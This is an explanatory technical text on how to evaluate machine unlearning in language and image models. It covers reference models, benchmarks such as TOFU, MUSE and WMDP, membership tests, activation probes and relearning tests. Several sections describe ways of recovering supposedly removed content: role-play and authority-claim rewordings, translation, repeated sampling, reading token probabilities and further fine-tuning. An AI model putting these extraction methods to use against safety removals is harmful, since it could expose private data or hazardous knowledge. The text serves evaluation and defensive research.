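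Repeating only the last stage of fine-tuning without the forget set, as TOFU does, avoids retraining the whole model. The resulting model is a proper reference for anything the original model could have learned only in that stage. If the same facts were also in the pretraining data, the reference model has them too, and comparing the unlearned model with it cannot show whether the facts are gone.

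### Whether a claim without a reference is a claim of unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that a claim that doesn't state a reference model is not a claim of machine unlearning. A model can score low on forget-set questions because it refuses to answer, produces gibberish or is no longer influenced by the data, and the score alone doesn't show which.

In place of retraining a large model from scratch, they accept a rerun of the relevant fine-tuning stage, a smaller-scale retraining study, or the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set entered training, provided that researchers state in their claim what the substitute approximates and leaves out. Anyone with none of these should describe the work as something other than unlearning, such as preventing disclosure.

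Someone who has only a model's weights could object that this makes the name of an operation depend on who performs it. The same algorithm, applied to the same model, would count as unlearning for a developer that kept its data and as suppression for everyone else. Yoon and colleagues answer a similar objection by separating the definition from what is feasible, since a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. On this view, both have done the same thing to the model, but only the developer has evidence about how close the result is to retraining.

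That answer is convincing for example removal, where the goal is defined by a model that never had the examples. It is less convincing when the purpose is to keep dangerous instructions from users, because matching a retrained model might not achieve that. Evaluators who have no retrained model then lose little by not calling the result "unlearning". They can report how the model changed from the original, which unseen examples they used for comparison and why they think those examples are similar.

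### Forget quality, and several measures at once

TOFU's forget quality tests whether an unlearned model and a retrained one have similar ratios of wrong-answer to right-answer probability. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of questions on which each model's ratio falls below a given value and finds the largest gap between the two shares across all values. Maini and colleagues preferred it to tests that compare averages, which would miss other differences between the two sets of ratios. They used a ratio because two models that never saw the forget set can give the same answer different probabilities even when their training runs differ only in random seed.

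A high p-value means the test detected no difference, which is more likely with fewer questions. TOFU has 40 questions for two authors, so the largest gap must exceed about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the 400 questions for twenty authors, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A method that leaves the same gap in both cases could therefore pass for two authors but fail for twenty.

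The score also depends on which wording of the right answer the scorer uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality on their logarithmic scale, where zero is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in the examples they print, the model still recited its training answers word for word. TOFU scores a paraphrase of each answer, and gradient ascent had made the paraphrases less likely while barely changing the likelihood of the original sentences. When Cho and colleagues scored the original sentences, forget quality was −31.05. The TOFU score of −5.03 is still a clear failure by the 0.05 threshold, but a reader could mistake the improvement for partial forgetting.

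In 2024, MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books, marked a move towards using several measures at once. According to Yoon and colleagues, its six criteria include whether the model still reproduces passages verbatim, whether it can answer questions about their content, and whether a membership test can still detect them. Together, these would expose a model that has lost the exact wording but kept the facts.

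MUSE uses different standards for different criteria. It compares the membership result with that of a retrained model, but for verbatim text and factual knowledge it treats less overlap with the right answer as better. By that second standard, SimNPO's score of zero on the books questions was a success, even though the retrained model scored much higher. Yoon and colleagues also report that several later papers use TOFU without its reference model and judge success by whether the right answer has disappeared. This creates the same problem in a benchmark that was designed to avoid it.

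### Comparing the whole range of answers

Cho and colleagues proposed a measure called FADE that needs no prepared answers. For each question $q$, the tester draws 100 answers from the reference model and 100 from the unlearned model, then computes how probable each model finds its own answers and the other's. With $p_r$ for the reference model's probabilities and $p_u$ for the unlearned model's,

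$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(a\mid q)}{p_u(a\mid q)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(a\mid q)}{p_r(a\mid q)}\right].$$

FADE is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives "photographer" and "dermatologist" 50 per cent each, and the unlearned model gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The two terms are then about 0.51 and 0.37, so FADE is 0.88. Retrained models also differ from one another, so Cho and colleagues used the FADE between retrained models with different random seeds as the target.

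None of the five methods tested on TOFU came near the target. NPO and a method based on preferred refusals often levelled off far from it. Gradient ascent, with or without training on retained data, moved the model further from the reference model as unlearning went on.

In one example, NPO and gradient ascent went wrong by making an answer far less likely than retraining did. The question asked for the profession of an invented author's father. Three retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15, 41 and 18 per cent. They had not been trained on the author, but they had learned what such answers look like and made similar guesses. The probability was about one in ten trillion after NPO and effectively zero after gradient ascent. The gradient-ascent model repeated the word "narratives" instead.

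The image results are starker. Cho and colleagues removed the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, one at a time, from an image generator. Before unlearning, FADE was between 84 and 108, compared with less than 2 between two retrained models. Unlearning raised it to between 149 and 342, with an increase for all four methods and all three styles. Yet two of these methods were at least 98 per cent successful by the benchmark's usual measure, which uses a classifier to check whether images still show the unwanted style. When asked for a Van Gogh, retrained models produced a consistent but wrong style, while models unlearned with those two methods produced pictures with no particular style. These FADE values rely on an approximation, because an image generator's exact probabilities take too much computation.

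A model can have a high FADE value even if the removed content is gone. The measure has no upper limit, so answers to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. A refusal also counts as a large departure if retrained models would have guessed. That is appropriate for a test of retrain equivalence, but the same score would not matter to someone who wants a model to decline questions about a pathogen.

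### Membership tests for each example

A membership test that pools all examples can miss the ones that unlearning failed to remove. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compared pooled tests with one that builds a separate rule for each example. The tester trains many copies of the model, known as shadow models. Some train on the example and then unlearn it, and others never train on it. The tester records how confidently each copy gives the example its correct label, fits one bell curve to each group, and checks which curve better fits the examined model's score.

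For instance, suppose the copies that unlearned a photograph score around 2, the copies that never saw it score around 4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the examined model scores 2.5, the curve for the first group is 2.7 times as high at that point as the curve for the second. The test gives a probability of 73 per cent that the model once trained on the photograph.

Hayes and colleagues ran the comparison on thousands of unlearned image classifiers. Before unlearning, both tests were right over 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the pooled test's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, close to guessing, but the per-example test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The pooled test still ranked the methods in much the same order, so it may be good enough for choosing between them, even though it understates the exposure.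 Unlearning also made some people's data easier to detect. For one method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, the test's confidence rose for nearly 70 per cent of the retained examples.

They repeated the test on Google's language model PaLM 2, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 examples of their own. When they tried to unlearn invented private facts or false answers by training further on retained data, the per-example test stayed at least 80 per cent accurate. They estimated each curve from only ten models, so these figures are rougher than those for images.

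In their RULI framework, Naderloui and colleagues separated two questions that this test combines. The first is whether an outsider could tell that an example was removed from the training data rather than never included. To answer it, evaluators should compare the example with unseen examples put through a model that has also undergone unlearning, since unlearning changes a model's answers to those as well. The second is whether the model treats the example as a retrained model would, which evaluators can test by comparing it with retrained models.

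The two tests can give very different results. For a method that shrinks many weights towards zero, the privacy test caught only 1.4 per cent of the removed examples at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, little better than chance. But the comparison with retraining correctly told the method's results from those of retraining 81 per cent of the time.

The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of test. Naderloui and colleagues targeted strongly memorised photographs in a forget set that also contained weakly memorised ones. For an unlearning method called SCRUB, the older per-example test caught 1.1 per cent of random photographs from one class and 8.6 per cent of the strongly memorised ones, at the same false-alarm rate. RULI caught 11.8 per cent of the strongly memorised ones. On small language models, RULI caught as many as 54 per cent of the sequences, each seven word pieces long,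 that a form of gradient ascent was supposed to have removed. A tester who samples the forget set at random will mostly draw examples that were never at much risk.

Both tests need shadow models trained in the same way as the model being tested. Naderloui and colleagues used 90 for their image experiments. Someone with a downloaded model of unknown origin could train such models only for a fine-tuning stage they can repeat.

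### Forget-set scores that are too low

A model that never saw the forget set will still guess some answers correctly. Suppose the model being judged answers 40 per cent of comparable unseen questions correctly but fails all ten questions about one person. If the answers were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time. It is more likely that somebody trained the model to fail on that person, which reveals that the person was in the forget set. With yes-or-no questions, consistently wrong answers can even disclose the content, because reversing them gives the correct answers.

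Hayes and colleagues saw this happen with random strings in PaLM 2. After two passes of unlearning, the test could barely detect them. With further passes, the strings' loss became abnormally large, and by the tenth the test was as accurate as it had been before unlearning. They also tried dropping each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the level of models not trained on it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling, probably because the model was learning to give all random strings a low probability, and the test was still over 75 per cent accurate when they stopped unlearning.

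The right target is therefore the score that a model trained without the data would get, and a large departure in either direction counts against retrain equivalence. Polat and colleagues give a precise bound on this departure. For example, if retraining leaves an average loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an algorithm that raises it to 0.5 cannot satisfy the definition of unlearning with $\delta=0$ and any $\varepsilon$ below about 1.6. A low score is still acceptable for someone who wants dangerous answers gone and doesn't mind if users can tell that something was removed.

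### Tests that need no retrained model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, offer a test for people who cannot retrain. Their idea is that examples which shaped a model's weights together leave related traces in its internal activations, and that unseen examples do not. The tester splits the forget set at random into two halves of $n$ examples and computes the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion,

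$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}(KHLH).$$

$K$ contains the similarity between the activations of every pair of examples in one half, $L$ contains the same for the other half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The statistic is large when the patterns of similarity in the two halves match. The tester reshuffles one half 200 times to get a range of values for the statistic, then repeats the procedure for a group of known training examples and a group of known unseen ones. The removal passes the test if the forget set's range is closer to the unseen group's than to the training group's.

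In one experiment, researchers removed a tenth of the training photographs and tested 100 groups of 1,000 of them. For retrained models, the test classed 87 per cent of the groups as unseen using the final layer, and 94 per cent using the layer before it. For the unlearning method Unroll, the figures were 3 and 4 per cent. Yet Unroll and the retrained models scored the same on an ordinary membership test.

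For a method that trains the model on random labels, the test classed about 84 per cent of the groups as unseen, almost as many as after retraining. But that method's accuracy on the removed photographs was 98.6 per cent, against 93.3 for retrained models, so by that measure the photographs had left a trace that this test alone would not have revealed. It is also somewhat unclear what the statistic detects. It does not pair particular examples in one half with examples in the other, so it may respond to how tightly the activations cluster, which training also changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that it may pick up general forgetting as well as deliberate unlearning.

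The test is unreliable on small forget sets. With groups of 400, its F1 score for telling seen from unseen data (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and network. The test also needs access to activations and some examples known to be in the training data. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded model has such examples from its own fine-tuning, but someone who has a model without its training records may have none. The main experiments used image classifiers, so the test's value for language models is unknown.

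Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise a related worry, that a membership test may fail only because it is weak. They argue that unlearning gives examples internal features that match neither those of training examples nor those of unseen ones, so a test built to separate those two groups can misjudge them. Their alternative, which trains no shadow models, treats the forget set's features as a mixture of the two groups and estimates what proportion looks unseen. This is in tension with their own argument, because a mixture of two groups cannot describe examples that belong to neither. The estimate also can't exceed 100 per cent, so an over-forgotten example could look the same as a correctly removed one.

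### Small changes to the questions

Any of these comparisons can fail if the questions are too easy to anticipate. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning in language models and found that 82 per cent used separate questions for the forget and retain sets. A method can do well on such a benchmark by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart.

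One study joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a removed author and one about an author the model should keep. A retrained model answered the question about the kept author and guessed at the other. A model trained to decline questions about removed authors tended to decline the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, either declined the whole request or answered both questions. Gradient ascent looked worse on the ordinary questions but gave steady results on the pairs, so the choice of questions affected which method seemed better.

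One test of unlearning for WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, changed only harmless questions that the model should still answer. It replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2" and left the correct option in place. The original model generally scored slightly higher on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones. A model that had undergone RMU, the benchmark's own unlearning method, lost 28 per cent of accuracy overall and scored close to chance. Without the original model as a control, a reader might have attributed the drop to the changed questions.

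They also built a filter that withheld any answer when the full name of a removed author appeared in the question or the reply. It blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget-set questions and none of the others, without changing the model's weights. On WMDP, they found that ECO's classifier had learned to recognise the word "college" in a heading that the test software added to the harmless questions. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy fell below chance, to 37 per cent.

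Cho and colleagues later found that a score can also change greatly when the question stays the same and only the reference answer is paraphrased. A tester can reduce the risk of a misleading score by writing new questions after the unlearning, including some that mix removed and retained subjects, and putting them all to both the original and the unlearned model.

### How many questions a pass requires

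Suppose a tester asks 40 questions and the model reveals nothing. If its true rate of leaking were $p$, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ independent questions would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no leaks are found, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 7 per cent for 40 questions and about 1 per cent for 300. One leak among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate may be too high for a public model, because someone who drew 100 independent answers would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one leak.

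The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. TOFU's smallest task has 40 questions about only two authors. If a model tends to forget either everything about an author or nothing, the tester has in effect made two observations, and the formula then allows a rate as high as 78 per cent. Spreading the questions over many people or documents is better than asking many about each.

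Showing that two scores match takes more questions than finding no leaks. If a model gets 40 per cent right on 300 forget-set questions and on 300 unseen ones, the true difference could still be about 8 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 740 questions of each kind. The tester should choose the acceptable difference before running the test and check that the whole margin of error falls within it, since "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few questions. The margins of error also apply only to the kind of question sampled, so 300 plain questions in English don't show how much the model would reveal in another language or to someone trying to trick it.

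## Test whether the removed content can be reached by other questions

A model that fails every direct question about the removed content may still reveal it when asked in another way. An access path is any way of asking or probing that might extract the information, such as paraphrasing a question, translating it, asking a chain of related questions or reading the model's internal activations. The removal should block every access path available to the people it is meant to guard against.

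Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish success on one fixed set of questions from what they call information inaccessibility, where no method in a stated family can recover the content. They accept that no experiment can certify inaccessibility, since an untried method may work, and recommend that benchmarks report the methods tried.

A retrained model would also give some of the removed answers, so the results in the third column of the table count as leaks only if they occur more often than in a suitable control.

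| Access path | What the tester varies | What counts as a leak | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and persuasion | The phrasing, format or pretext of the question | The removed fact in a reply | Queries |
| Other languages and scripts | The language or alphabet, with the meaning fixed | The removed fact in any language | Queries |
| Related facts | The question, so that its answer depends on the removed fact | A right answer that retained facts do not supply | Queries |
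| Slightly altered inputs | Small details of a forget-set input | A right answer where a retrained model gives a wrong one | Queries for random changes, weights for calculated ones |
| Persistent questioning | The number of answers drawn | The removed fact in at least one of them | Queries |
| Output scores | Nothing in the question, only how the tester reads the result | The right answer stands out among the alternatives | Queries to a service that reports probabilities |
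| Internal representations | The layer and the method of reading it | A signal for the removed content | Weights |

### Rewording and persuasion

Researchers at UMass Amherst and Microsoft tested rewording on TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on all 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. They also presented the work on the Microsoft Research blog on 30 November 2026, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

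Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their forget quality was 0.266 and 0.405 for two removed authors and almost zero for twenty, so the team did not attack them. The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the weights. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text away from their original values. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 for forget quality, whether they removed two, ten or twenty authors.

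For the attack, a second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about two removed authors in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, hypotheticals, multiple choice and text to complete. When an attempt failed, the second model revised the wording and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

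| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Success of direct requests (%) | Success of multiple choice (%) | Average over eight styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5 |

The paper calls the model in the last row the "unprotected base model", presumably the fine-tuned model before unlearning.

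Each of these average rates is a share of 320 replies about two invented people, after retries, to an attacker that already knew what to ask, so it is not the chance that a real secret would leak. A score just above 0.2 means that the judge found about a fifth of the answer in the reply, which would be useless if the secret were a phone number. The judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the verdict on seven. Of the other three, one was a SimNPO reply that scored 0.739 despite naming an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. Another stated the correct fact and scored 0.190. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

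The study's bigger omission is an attack rate for a model retrained without the two authors. Its main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. If a retrained model scored 60 per cent under the same judge, training on the two authors would account for 27.5 points of the original 87.5, and NPO would have removed over half of them. If it scored 10 per cent, NPO would have removed about a fifth of the points due to training. Gupta and colleagues needed a retrained model to compute forget quality, so they could have run the attack on it too.

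Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the leakage, however. One reply from the NPO model reproduced a long sentence from the training answers about how an author's parents had influenced his style, and the AltPO model correctly named a literary prize. If the answers were easy to guess, all four models should have produced them, but leakage scores for the same question and style were only weakly correlated between methods (at most 0.29).

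The attacks may also have added less than the contrast with forget quality suggests. Direct requests, which differ little from the plain questions, succeeded at least 77.5 per cent of the time. Forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers and, with only 40 questions, can detect just large differences, whereas the judge scores the replies the model writes. Scoring replies to the plain questions with the same judge would show how much of the contrast comes from the attacks and how much from the change of measure.

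### Other languages and scripts

Lizzo and Heck tested whether unlearning in one language carries over to others. They used cTOFU, a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. They removed twenty authors in one language with their own method, UNLEARN, then measured forget quality in the other languages, counting a p-value above 0.1 as a pass.

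Lizzo and Heck tested UNLEARN on three models. When both removal and testing were in English, it passed on all three, scoring 0.257 on Llama 3, 0.215 on Mixtral and 0.315 on Aya 23. None of the six other methods, including NPO, passed. When they tested the English removal on Llama 3 in other languages, it passed in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in Hindi written in its own script. A removal in Hindi passed in Hindi but did not carry over consistently to the other languages.

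Poor translation probably does not explain the Hindi failure. Bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 per cent of a sample of 400 items in Hindi script, compared with 94.25 per cent in the romanised version, which passed. Lizzo and Heck found a likely cause in the weights. Removing the part that the languages share made the model forget in all of them, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

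A model that fails the forget quality test in Hindi may not be leaking the removed facts. Forget quality detects any difference from a retrained model, so a model can also fail because it answers Hindi questions badly. Lizzo and Heck report that models generally had lower utility as well as weaker forgetting in Hindi and Chinese written in their own scripts. Counting correct answers in each language is a better test of whether a model still reveals the facts. The cross-language results also cover only Lizzo and Heck's own unlearning method and invented facts that the models learned in fine-tuning.

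Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages without adding any attack, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 per cent) leaked. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3, a threshold they had not checked against human judgment. If the scorer compared Hindi replies with English answers, even a correct reply could score close to zero, so the zero rates are weak evidence that the model doesn't leak in those three languages.

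### Related facts and slightly altered inputs

A tester can also ask a question that depends on the removed fact without mentioning it. If the fact is where someone was born, the question might be about the currency of that country. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared such multi-step questions with direct ones under three methods of recovering removed knowledge, and the multi-step questions often recovered more. This may be because unlearning on direct questions suppresses the usual route to a fact but leaves its links to other facts intact. But the answer to an indirect question can also be easier to guess, since many birthplaces share a currency. To account for guessing, the tester should ask the same questions about comparable people who never appeared in the training data.

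For images, the equivalent of rewording is a change too small for a person to notice. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines a removed photograph as having residual knowledge if the unlearned model tends to classify slightly altered copies correctly where a retrained model gets them wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, over 7 per cent of the removed photographs had residual knowledge under changes of size 0.03. A tester can try random changes with queries alone, but normally needs the model's weights to calculate the most effective change.

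Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement between unlearned and retrained models is inevitable, even with certified unlearning. Their proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. It then gives a lower bound on the probability that they disagree on a given input or on one close to it. This bound can be no higher than

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}},$$

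which is about 3 in 100,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is one in 100,000. "Inevitable" therefore means only that the probability is above zero. Disagreement also includes inputs that only the retrained model gets right, which would not reveal anything about the removed photographs. The 7 per cent is stronger evidence, though two retrained models will also differ on some altered photographs, and a tester should measure how often. The experiments cover image classifiers, so they do not show how language models respond to small changes such as misspellings.

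### Persistent questioning and output scores

Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of giving the right one-word answer and a 40 per cent chance of giving a particular wrong one. Greedy decoding always returns the wrong answer, but ten random samples will include the right one 97 per cent of the time. *Leak@k*, an ICML paper, measures the chance that removed content appears in at least one of $k$ sampled answers. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, almost all the existing methods it tested leaked by this measure, including many that looked successful under greedy decoding.

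With enough draws, a retrained model will also produce the right answer by luck. In the earlier example of an invented author's father, even the retrained model least likely to answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" gave that answer about 15 per cent of the time, so ten draws would include it about 80 per cent of the time. The tester therefore needs to compare the unlearned model's rate with a reference at the same number of draws, $k$. It also matters whether an attacker could pick out the right answer, as they might by trying each password in a list. A list of possible diagnoses may tell them very little if they have no way to check which one is right.

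Some services report the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose, which gives outsiders more information than the answers alone, without access to the weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used these probabilities to test a model that had unlearned people's postcodes by a form of gradient ascent. The model wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode and scored 100 per cent for forget quality, yet the probabilities revealed 97 per cent of the postcodes. Gradient ascent may make recovery easier by pushing the correct digits to the bottom of the probability ranking, where they stand out as much as they would at the top. A provider can block this method by withholding the probabilities, but anyone who has the weights can compute them.

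### Traces in internal representations

A network turns each input into a series of internal activations before its last layer converts them into an answer. Changing only the last layer can alter the answers and leave everything before it untouched. Such a change can still pass the usual tests of unlearning. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) restricted several unlearning methods to the last layer of an image classifier. The methods lowered accuracy on the removed class about as much as when applied to the whole network, and often kept slightly more accuracy on the other classes.

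They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen activations to look for the removed classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on those classes. Except for the original model, each model's own answers were right at most 5.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | 1 of 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20 of 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
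| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

The probe found the removed classes even in the retrained models (second row), which had never seen them, because features learned from other pictures also separate these classes. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that an unlearned model kept the class. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored higher than all the unlearned models and even the original. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the unlearned models scored at least 24 points above the retrained one, which is good evidence that something of the removed classes remained.

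Gao and colleagues treat a lower probe score as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. One version of their remedy lowered the score to 31.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, which departs from retrain equivalence.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used retrained models as the standard. They trained ten image classifiers without one class of CIFAR-10 and kept another retrained model as a control. They measured how closely the activations of the control and of each unlearned model matched those of the ten on the removed class, where 1 is a perfect match. The control scored 0.800. Models unlearned with SCRUB and SSD, which both had zero accuracy on the class, scored 0.517 and 0.603. Yong and colleagues count a mismatch as detected only if it falls outside the normal variation among retrained models in at least 95 per cent of resamplings, and they do not treat a match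 as proof of forgetting.

A model can differ from retrained models for reasons other than traces of the removed data. Another method, Amnesiac, scored 0.087, far below the original model's 0.580. Its activations had moved away from those of the retrained models, possibly because unlearning scrambled the activations. This test can therefore show that an unlearned model is not equivalent to a retrained one, but not that anyone could recover the removed class.

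For language models, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, built an audit called J-Access. It translates activations from the middle and later layers into the words they would push the model towards. The tester asks questions that point to a removed author without naming them, keeps only those where the model's answer does not give the name, and checks whether part of the name is among the ten strongest words inside. If $A$ is the share of questions where this happens, the score is

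$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

so 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. Across 398 published models that had unlearned twenty TOFU authors, the median was 0.69, and 85 per cent gave the name more often than the retrained model did. The median for NPO was 0.00, so traces of this kind are not a feature of every method.

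### What follows from a trace

An activation pattern associated with the removed content may have come from something else. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, note that a language model can represent people or brands with no obvious connection along overlapping directions, so a signal near a removed person's name may reflect information about someone else that the model should keep. The probe may also supply the removed information. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on labelled pictures that included the removed classes, so part of its accuracy came from those labels. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns of the same problem in tests of language models and recommends adding as little information as possible during testing.

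A trace is more convincing if changing it brings the answers back. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports such a test on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. The model answered 31 per cent of WMDP's four-choice biology questions correctly, not far above chance. The experimenters computed the average difference between its activations on those questions and on general ones, then removed that direction at one layer. Accuracy rose to 49 per cent, while general knowledge stayed about the same. Random changes of equal size had no effect. Since the direction came from the unlearned model alone, the recovered answers must have too. Restoring one block of the original model's layers raised accuracy to as much as 63 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of what the unlearned model had kept, because the restored layers may have brought back knowledge it had lost.

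An Anthropic study found similar effects with WMDP's computer-security questions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of asking for a letter. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several of them, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. Some of these questions may be easy to answer from ordinary computing knowledge, so a model that never saw the hazardous texts would be a useful comparison here too.

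Whether such a trace means the removal failed depends on why the content was removed. If the goal was to remove the influence of particular training examples, only the part of the trace that exceeds what a model retrained without them would show matters. If the goal is to keep dangerous instructions from people who hold the weights, a trace they can turn back into answers is a failure even if a retrained model has it too. A company that only serves answers has less reason to worry about activations its customers cannot read or change, provided the query tests find no leak.

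Without the training history, someone with the weights cannot build the retrained control, but they can still run the same audit on invented names or on comparable people who cannot have been in the training data. Song and colleagues checked J-Access this way and found no signal for authors who were not in the models' training data. This control shows that a signal is specific to the removed content, but not how much of that content a retrained model would have inferred from related data.

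The developer should also not train the model to do well on the audit that will be used to evaluate it. When Song and colleagues penalized high J-Access scores during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but more of the removed facts came back after a little further training.

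## Test whether further training brings the removed content back

A little further training can bring back content that questioning the model doesn't reveal. A relearning test trains a copy of the unlearned model and measures how much training it takes for the removed content to return. The removal is robust to relearning if the copy needs at least as much training to recover the content as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

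People who download a model's weights can train them as they like. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom, because they only upload data and the company trains the model without handing over the weights. The company can therefore inspect the data and test the new version before anyone uses it.

The owner can also accidentally undo a removal while updating the model for another purpose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) removed TOFU facts by several methods and then trained the models on harmless text. When the removal method was 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on text about the same topic restored nothing, but text with the same sentence structure brought the removed keywords back after a few updates. Checking that an update contains nothing about the removed subject may therefore miss the risk, so the owner should repeat the recovery tests on each new version.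 *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also measures recovery after ordinary instruction tuning on data without the removed content, and presents a method that reduces this recovery.

If a company keeps the weights private, offers no fine-tuning and never updates the model, outsiders cannot use further training to bring the removed content back. A relearning test then provides evidence only about what the weights still contain.

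### Training on one part of the forget set and testing on the other

The simplest relearning test is to train the model on the forget set and then question it about that set. *BLADE* (2026) reports such a test on TOFU. Its unlearning method left almost no leakage (0.010, compared with 1.230 for NPO, where lower is better), but the model did badly after training on the forget set again. Any model that can learn would recover to some extent in this test, because the training data includes the answers.

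Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the forget set at random into two parts, T and V. The developer unlearns both. The tester then trains the model on T and tests it only on V. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out V from T. For example, knowing the year of one battle doesn't help anyone work out the year of an unrelated treaty. If training on T restores V, the answers to V must still have been in the weights, and the training only made the model produce them again.

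Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the V questions correctly before unlearning, 30 per cent after it, and 74 per cent after training on T. Unlearning took away 50 points and the training returned 44 of them, so the share recovered is

$$\frac{74-30}{80-30}=88\%.$$

Deeb and Roger instead report the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the training divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. If the original model still scores 80 per cent, their rate for this example is 74/80, or 92.5 per cent. Their rate cannot fall to zero on multiple-choice questions, because a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed among four options would still get 25/80, or 31 per cent. But training the original model too gives both models the same practice with the question format, so a gain from practice alone is not mistaken for recovered knowledge.

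The split design suits collections of independent facts but, according to Deeb and Roger, not skills such as programming, where training on one half helps with the other. It would also be hard to use for one person's records, because there may be too few facts to split, and facts such as home town, school and employer provide clues to one another.

### The comparison with a model that never had the content

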